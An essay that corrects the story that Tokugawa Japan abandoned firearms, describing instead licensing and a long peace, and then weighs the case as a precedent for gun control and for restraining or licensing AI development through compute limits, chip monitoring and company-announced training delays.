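Japan is a better test because effective guns arrived at a known date, 1543. If Parker's explanation is right, the great changes in Japanese warfare should have come after that date. Morillo finds that they began earlier. From the late fifteenth century, daimyo were taking control of compact territories, taxing them more effectively, and gathering their warriors in castle towns as something like paid standing armies. They were also replacing mounted warriors with massed infantry. A set of maxims from about 1481, attributed to the daimyo Asakura Toshikage, advises against famous swords because a man with a sword worth 10,000 cash will not defeat a hundred men whose spears cost 100 cash each.

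So when guns arrived, daimyo gave them to armies that already existed and obeyed orders. Most of Morillo's figures for the size of those armies date from the 1550s or later, so they don't fully show that the armies came before guns. But guns were still scarce in the 1550s. The 300 matchlocks that the Takeda ordered in 1555 would have equipped about 3 percent of an army of 10,000, roughly the size the Hōjō could raise in 1559.

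If politics drove military change before 1600, a different kind of politics could also stop it. Morillo stresses that the daimyo domains survived under the Tokugawa, each with its own troops, so Japan remained a federation of armed states. But the domains did not seriously compete militarily, and without that competition no new ways of fighting appeared. European states never reached a comparable settlement and kept competing, first in Europe and then across the world. Morillo regards the Tokugawa peace as a remarkable political accomplishment and evidence of the control that "politics and power could exercise over technology".

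Restriction and peace are less distinct explanations than Astroth and Lorge suggest, because the shogunate maintained the peace by holding hostages, limiting fortifications, placing loyal lords near those whose loyalty it doubted, and making all of them spend heavily on journeys to Edo. Gun licensing was a minor part of this system. Licensing probably did more to stop new gunnery by helping to prevent a war than by keeping gunsmiths idle.

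### The flintlock and samurai taste

The samurai's enthusiasm for gunnery schools is hard to reconcile with their supposed contempt for guns, but their taste for marksmanship may have made the flintlock less attractive to them. Hoya, a historian at the University of Tokyo, contrasts Western armies' reliance on massed fire with the Japanese emphasis on individual marksmanship. A flintlock is most useful to soldiers packed closely together, because it spares them from handling loose powder next to a neighbour's burning cord. It is less useful to a man shooting at a target. SamuraiWiki notes that Japanese smiths occasionally made flintlocks and suggests that shooters may have preferred the matchlock because it had less recoil.

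The Dutch kept offering flintlocks. In 1721 a Dutch captain presented one to Yoshimune, the shogun who would revive the great military hunts a few years later. He was a likely shogun to adopt the flintlock, but it remained a gift and a curiosity. Japanese gunsmiths did make smaller improvements. According to MLIT, those at Kunitomo gradually made barrels narrower and lighter and began to use screws in the locks. One would expect these changes from craftsmen whose customers wanted a handier gun and were not fighting wars.

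Missing the flintlock probably did Japan little harm, because European muskets of the time were also smooth-barrelled and inaccurate at a distance. The rifle mattered more because it was far more accurate at long range. Hoya reproduces the results of a test in which twenty men fired ten shots each at a target six feet high and twenty feet wide. Some used percussion muskets, smooth-barrelled guns fired by a small explosive cap. Others used Minié rifles, whose grooved barrels spin the bullet. At 100 yards the muskets hit with 74.5 percent of their shots and the rifles with 94.5 percent. At 400 yards the figures were 4.5 and 52.5 percent. Western armies adopted rifles of this kind as their standard weapon in the middle of the nineteenth century, just as Western warships began to appear off Japan in earnest.

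### Foreign warships and rearmament

In 1825 the scholar Aizawa Seishisai argued that Japan could resist foreign influence only by adopting foreign weapons. Britain's defeat of China in the Opium War of 1839–42 strengthened his argument, and in 1842 Sakuma Shōzan reported unfavourably on the coastal defences around Edo. The gunnery teacher Takashima Shūhan introduced Western drill, in which infantry, cavalry and artillery worked together. But the shogunate was short of money, and Tokugawa Nariaki, the lord of Mito, tried and failed to raise funds for rearmament.

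In 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry of the United States Navy sailed a squadron of warships into Edo Bay and demanded that Japan open its ports. The shogunate could not defend the country alone, so it urged the daimyo to make their own guns, after two centuries of trying to limit the supply. According to the Nippon Foundation essay, every domain hurried to improve its firearms. In 1855 the shogunate planned to make 10,000 guns at an armoury in Edo. Japanese workshops could evidently still make guns in quantity, since Hoya reports that gunnery teachers working under contract had produced 8,000 by 1861, mostly copies of an 1845 Dutch musket.

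But they were copying a weapon that was going out of date. In 1861 the shogunate's magistrate Egawa planned to make 2,000 guns on a newer American pattern. Japanese smiths could not make the next improvement, the breech-loading rifle, which a soldier loads from the rear of the barrel without exposing himself. Domains that wanted the latest guns had to import them. Satsuma, in southern Kyushu, bought about 6,600 guns from foreign merchants at Nagasaki in 1867 and 1868.

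Satsuma had already seen how far behind the matchlock was. In February 1865 its lord watched a master of Japanese gunnery and his best pupils compete at 200 yards against an eleven-year-old boy with an American breech-loader. The master and his pupils mostly missed the metal target, about three feet across, and the few balls that hit it left faint white marks. The boy missed the bullseye three times, but all his bullets went halfway into the metal.

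The following year the shogunate sent an army against Chōshū, a rebellious domain in the far west of Honshu, and the campaign failed. A samurai from Kaga who studied the fighting at Kokura wrote that the Chōshū men scattered, hid and fired from cover, and that their units "did not have a single spear". The shogunate was by then rebuilding its own forces around riflemen, and conscripts eventually made up half of them. Satsuma and Chōshū led the coalition that overthrew the shogunate in 1868. The new government asked other domains only for riflemen, artillerymen and the officers they needed.

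The speed of this change is hard to reconcile with the idea that samurai taste or class interest had kept better guns out. Samurai had good reason to fear an army of commoners with rifles, but samurai from Satsuma and Chōshū were among the first to build one, and they did not have to give up the old warrior culture to do it. In August 1868 a soldier shot an enemy scout from about thirty feet away, then took the man's rifle, two swords and head as trophies. But the danger to their class was real. In 1873 the government that the Satsuma and Chōshū samurai had put in power introduced universal conscription, and military service was no longer a samurai privilege.

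## The case as a precedent, from nuclear weapons to AI

Perrin was thinking of nuclear weapons, but many writers who took up his story were arguing about guns. Enomoto traces the story's spread through English-language research on small arms and news reports, and back to Japan. Writers on AI also use it, sometimes as one item in a list, with no sign that historians reject it.

### The argument over gun control

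Michael Ashkenazi, a researcher at the Bonn International Centre for Conversion, told an elaborate version of the story that Japan gave up the gun in a 2012 book chapter. He awarded Japan a mock prize for the most successful gun-control programme and drew four lessons from its example: governments should treat guns and violence as separate problems, give local leaders a stake in the controls, make the gun shameful, and make sure people feel safe.

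Some of this still holds after the historians' corrections. Villagers had less need to carry weapons once their domain dealt with bandits and hostile neighbours, so Ashkenazi is probably right about safety. Separating guns from violence fits the real Tokugawa villages, which had plenty of guns and very little shooting, better than the gun-free ones he described. But samurai took shooting lessons and lords paraded their gunners, so they can hardly have thought the gun shameful.

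Other scholars repeated the story more briefly. David Hemenway, a professor of health policy at Harvard, wrote that Japan gave up the gun for three centuries from the late sixteenth century, a period that would include the invasion of Korea and the battle of Sekigahara. Adachi Kenki, who teaches international relations in Japan, used the case to illustrate "norm-grafting", in which people accept a new rule because it attaches to one they already hold. He thought the rejection of guns had attached itself to the samurai spirit and the cult of the sword. Enomoto explains that Japanese arms control specialists tend to read English-language literature instead of their own country's historians.

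Opponents of gun control accepted the same facts but drew the opposite lesson. David Kopel, a member of the National Rifle Association and research director of the Independence Institute, argued that Hideyoshi and the shogunate could remove guns only because Japan was an isolated island under a dictatorship. He also argued that modern Japanese gun laws work because the culture formed in those centuries puts the group before the individual, and that Western democracies neither could nor should copy them.

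The correction also weakens Kopel's argument, because the dictatorship he describes left guns in the villages and let the villagers help decide who held them. Enomoto suggests that the real history offers Americans practical lessons in licensing, registration, background checks, safe storage and trust between the public and the authorities. But Kopel still has a point about coercion. Enomoto's own account includes a 1610 order that threatened to execute a whole village if its people fought with guns, so it is hard to say how much of the restraint came from trust and how much from fear.

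Enomoto traces Japan's present gun law to the American-led occupation after 1945, though both sides assumed that it continues an old tradition. The occupiers ordered the Japanese government to collect civilians' arms and overruled its attempt to exempt swords. By the end of March 1946 the authorities had confiscated about 396,000 rifles, 384,000 hunting rifles and 898,000 Japanese swords. An ordinance that June banned most civilian weapons, and the 1958 law kept the ban. Low gun crime in Japan today is therefore poor evidence for anything the Tokugawa did.

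### Joy, Maas and the question of relinquishing AI

For AI, the question goes back at least to 2000, when the computer scientist Bill Joy published the essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us". Joy doubted that any shield against the most dangerous new technologies would work. "The only realistic alternative I see is relinquishment," he wrote, meaning limits on developing them, and he pointed to the history of arms control for nuclear and biological weapons. Matthijs Maas quotes this passage in *Paths Untaken* (2022) and asks whether such restraint would be feasible.

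Maas, who studies the law and governance of AI, observes that many people assume an attempt to stop developing advanced AI would fail. On this view, every company and state has a reason to continue because advanced AI promises military and economic advantages, and if a careful one stopped, a less scrupulous one would take its place. A worldwide ban would also be hard to negotiate, monitor and enforce.

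Maas counters this with a long list of technologies that people delayed, abandoned or never built. He sorts the delays by cause. English investors neglected mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. Neural networks, the basis of today's AI, may have been delayed by decades because early money and attention went to a rival approach. His example of a delay caused by government policy is "a 250-year Tokugawa Shogunate firearms ban". A second list covers technologies that governments and others deliberately gave up or declined to pursue. It includes radiological weapons, nuclear-powered aircraft, an early Soviet version of the internet, and most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states undertook or considered.

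He also argues that we undercount such cases because people forget the terrible weapons that governments never built. When people do hear of an abandoned project, they tend to assume that the government dropped it only because it could never have worked.

Maas thinks the record should make us less pessimistic about restraint but gives little ground for optimism, and he treats restraint as a backup strategy that may never be desirable. He presented the essay as work in progress and warned that many of the case studies would need further analysis. He also concedes that AI lacks several features that helped restraint in the past. Some abandoned technologies would have taken years to build, with an uncertain payoff and nothing profitable to sell along the way. Others were controlled by a single institution or disliked by the public. He adds that AI has few of the features that made coordinated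 bans on weapons possible.

*A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* (2022) uses the same Japanese case for the opposite purpose. According to the survey, Japan had largely eliminated firearms until 1853, when the threat of Western colonisation forced it to take them up again against the values of its elite. The case is one of several meant to show that competition has determined the course of history more than deliberate choice has. This account also needs correcting, because Japan already had guns in 1853 and needed better ones, and samurai led the change. But the survey's inference depends mainly on what happened after Perry arrived, so the correction weakens it less than it weakens Maas's.

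In *The Coming Wave*, a well-known popular book on AI, Suleyman and Bhaskar (2023) also ask Perrin's general question, whether societies have ever consciously said no to a new technology. They answer that technologies usually proliferate. Mustafa Suleyman co-founded the AI company DeepMind and now runs Microsoft AI. The book defines containment as the ability to monitor, curtail, control and potentially close down a technology. Tokugawa gun licensing was a fair example of containment by that definition, although nobody gave up guns.

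### What the error costs Maas's argument

The "250-year" in Maas's phrase is about right, counting from the order that sent the gunmakers to Nagahama in 1607 to Perry's arrival in 1853. But "ban" is wrong, as Perrin himself said that no shogun outlawed the gun. A corrected entry would read something like "two and a half centuries of licensing, during which guns hardly improved, mainly because Japan was at peace".

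If Japan is counted as one case among many, losing it matters little. Maas's two lists have sixteen numbered entries in total, several of which cover a whole group of projects. Japan is his only example of a delay caused by government policy, but other entries could replace it, such as the American decisions not to pursue nuclear-powered cruise missiles.

Losing Japan as a precedent matters more because many of the other technologies on the lists had never proved their worth. Nobody had built the ten-gigaton bomb that the physicist Edward Teller planned, so abandoning it meant giving up only a possibility. In Perrin's story, Japan gave up a weapon that had decided its greatest battles. That is much closer to what halting AI would require, because AI already works and makes money. Without Japan, Maas's strongest entry is probably the abandoned nuclear programmes. They were always better evidence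 for his purpose than Japan, because those governments turned down a weapon they knew to be effective while other states kept theirs.

Whether the error casts doubt on the rest of the list depends on how it arose. Maas warns against mistaking restraint for technical failure. Japan illustrates the opposite mistake, in which people see a decision to abstain from a technology where there was only a lack of need for it. The belief that Ottoman sultans banned printing may be a similar case, though Maas does not use it. A scholar's abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Did Ottoman Sultans ban print?* (2023) stresses how heavily this belief relies on a few early modern European accounts, and contrasts it with the surviving documents on the government's attitude. In both cases, Western writers noticed that a distant country had little of some technology and concluded that its ruler had forbidden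 it.

So the entries that most need checking are those that attribute a delay to a ruler's order or a people's taste. One is Maas's claim that electric cars declined in America because drivers came to see petrol cars as more masculine and better for touring. The limits of early batteries are an obvious alternative explanation. The cancelled American weapons projects are safer examples, because the cancellations did take place and only the motives are in doubt.

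A defender of the Japanese case might say that an analogy need not be exact to be useful. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found that they often used the comparison well despite large differences between the technologies. It gave researchers concepts, helped them avoid policies that would fail, and made radical proposals respectable enough to discuss. Perrin used Japan in the last of these ways. But a historical case can show that something is possible only if it happened, so this defence works only if Japan is cited for licensing guns rather than abandoning them.

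### Japan's conditions and AI's

*Putting the genie back in the barrel* offers an ingenious reason to take Japan seriously as a precedent. It compares Tokugawa Japan with the whole world instead of with a single country. Because Japan was nearly a closed system, disarming its warring houses was a little like disarming the world's warring powers. The essay also replies to Totman's point that guns merely went out of style. Its author would be perfectly happy for the world to scrap its nuclear weapons for that reason.

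The weakness of the comparison is that the Tokugawa defeated the other houses before regulating them. Nobody can subdue the world's AI developers in this way, so any limits would have to come from agreement. *The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026) sets out what such an agreement would involve and how governments could lose the chance to make one. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours strict limits on AI. Under his plan, states would prohibit training runs above a certain amount of computing, move all large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres, track the production of new chips, restrict research that would defeat the limit, and verify one another's compliance. Existing AI systems could stay in use. Apart from the prohibition, the plan looks more like the shogunate's licensing than the abandonment Perrin describes, including in moving equipment to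 places where officials can watch it.

**A single authority over the makers.** The shogunate had authority over Japan's gunmakers, though its control was imperfect, as the secret gun works at Sendai showed. No single authority governs AI developers. Barnett's nearest substitute is an agreement between the United States and China, with each bringing in its allies, and he warns that this will become harder to reach if AI development spreads to more countries. Evasion would also matter more with AI. A few hundred extra matchlocks at Sendai did not threaten the shogun, but a hidden group of chips might be enough to train a dangerous model, even if governments were tracking nearly all the others.

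**Closed borders.** The shogunate regulated foreign contact, sometimes very firmly according to *Japan and the World, 1450–1770*, but it never sealed the country. Inspectors can find guns because they are physical objects. AI chips are too, although smugglers already move them. Models are much harder to stop. The weights of a leading openly available model, the numbers it learns in training, take up about a terabyte and fit on an ordinary portable drive. According to Barnett, nobody yet knows how to prove to another state that every copy of a model is gone.

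**Having few workshops** is the condition that AI comes closest to meeting. A small number of factories make nearly all the most advanced AI chips, and a handful of suppliers provide the memory and lithography machines they need. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, which is hard to hide. But researchers keep reducing the computing needed for a given level of ability, by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year according to estimates Barnett cites. If so, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take 100 in a little over six years at the slower rate, and in under two years at the faster. Running a finished model already takes only a few chips. Japan's gunmaking also spread out, as village smiths took over much of the trade from Kunitomo and Sakai, but their guns were no more dangerous than the old ones.

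**Japan's ruling class gained from the limits.** The shogun stayed stronger than the daimyo, and the samurai kept their rank above armed commoners. In AI, the people with the most direct influence tend to gain from continued development. Barnett expects AI companies to lobby against restraint and notes that their leaders already believe in the benefits of building advanced AI. As businesses and armies come to depend on AI, more people will have something to lose from restraint. A country in the lead might gain from halting development everywhere, but its rivals would see this too. Hatz reports Boudreaux and colleagues' argument that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance.

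**For two centuries the shogunate faced no enemy with better guns.** This condition plainly does not hold for AI. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, estimates that American companies are usually a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Barnett therefore thinks that lasting restraint of almost any kind requires international verification, so that each state can see that its rivals have stopped too.

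### A delay by one company

Amodei gave those figures while explaining a small act of restraint. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, he announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably the model does what its makers intend. No accident prompted the delay. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to safety projects.

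By Amodei's figures, six weeks is roughly an eighth to a quarter of the American lead over China. Giving up that much time is a real sacrifice for a company when no rival has promised to do the same.

Anthropic has also promised to wait 14 days before using each new leading model in its own AI research, and Amodei proposes that all companies wait 60 to 90 days. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested such waits in a forecasting model built by the AI Futures Project, a research group. In the model, a 14-day wait delayed superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, by about 37 days, and a 60-day wait delayed it by about four months. The delays are longer than a single wait, presumably because the wait recurs with every new AI model, but they are still short because researchers keep using the previous one, which is only slightly worse,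 during each wait.

Amodei does not regard any of this as a step towards relinquishment. He calls pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, replies for the AI Futures Project that the essay is a step in the right direction but does not go far enough. In his view, making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead allows, so international coordination is probably necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try hard for an international agreement. If China seemed determined to race regardless, he would resume, as slowly as possible without losing. Both men treat a country's lead over its nearest rival as the limit on how long it can safely slow down alone, a limit the shogunate did not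 face until the nineteenth century.

### A model for licensing, or a warning about rivals

The corrected history can encourage anyone who wants to regulate AI. For generations, officials licensed guns, a dangerous but useful tool, by purpose and relied on neighbours to judge who could be trusted with them, and people rarely turned them on one another. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) sets out Amodei's proposals for AI legislation, which are similar in character. They include required risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators working inside the companies, and a limit on how fast AI may improve itself. One can find such measures plausible without believing that Japan gave up the gun.

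The parallel is weaker for rules about use. A whole village can hear a gunshot, but neighbours may not notice any sign that someone is misusing an AI model. Once a dangerous model exists, governments would also have to monitor the chips that run it as well as those that train new ones. Barnett thinks this would be very difficult and that preventing the training would be far easier. Licensing in Japan also did not have to hold back anyone who urgently wanted a better gun, whereas the hard part of restraining AI is holding back people who urgently want better models.

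The shogunate stopped trying to limit gunmaking once Perry's ships arrived, as Dafoe's theory would predict. On the pessimistic reading, this makes Japan a poor model for one company or one country acting alone.

But rivals can sometimes restrain themselves together. Barnett points to the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union let each other inspect their nuclear sites despite deep distrust. According to Hatz's summary, Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible once both superpowers were vulnerable and each saw an interest in keeping other countries from getting nuclear weapons. Tokugawa Japan never negotiated arms limits with an equal, so we cannot tell from its rush to rearm after 1853 whether such limits would have held.
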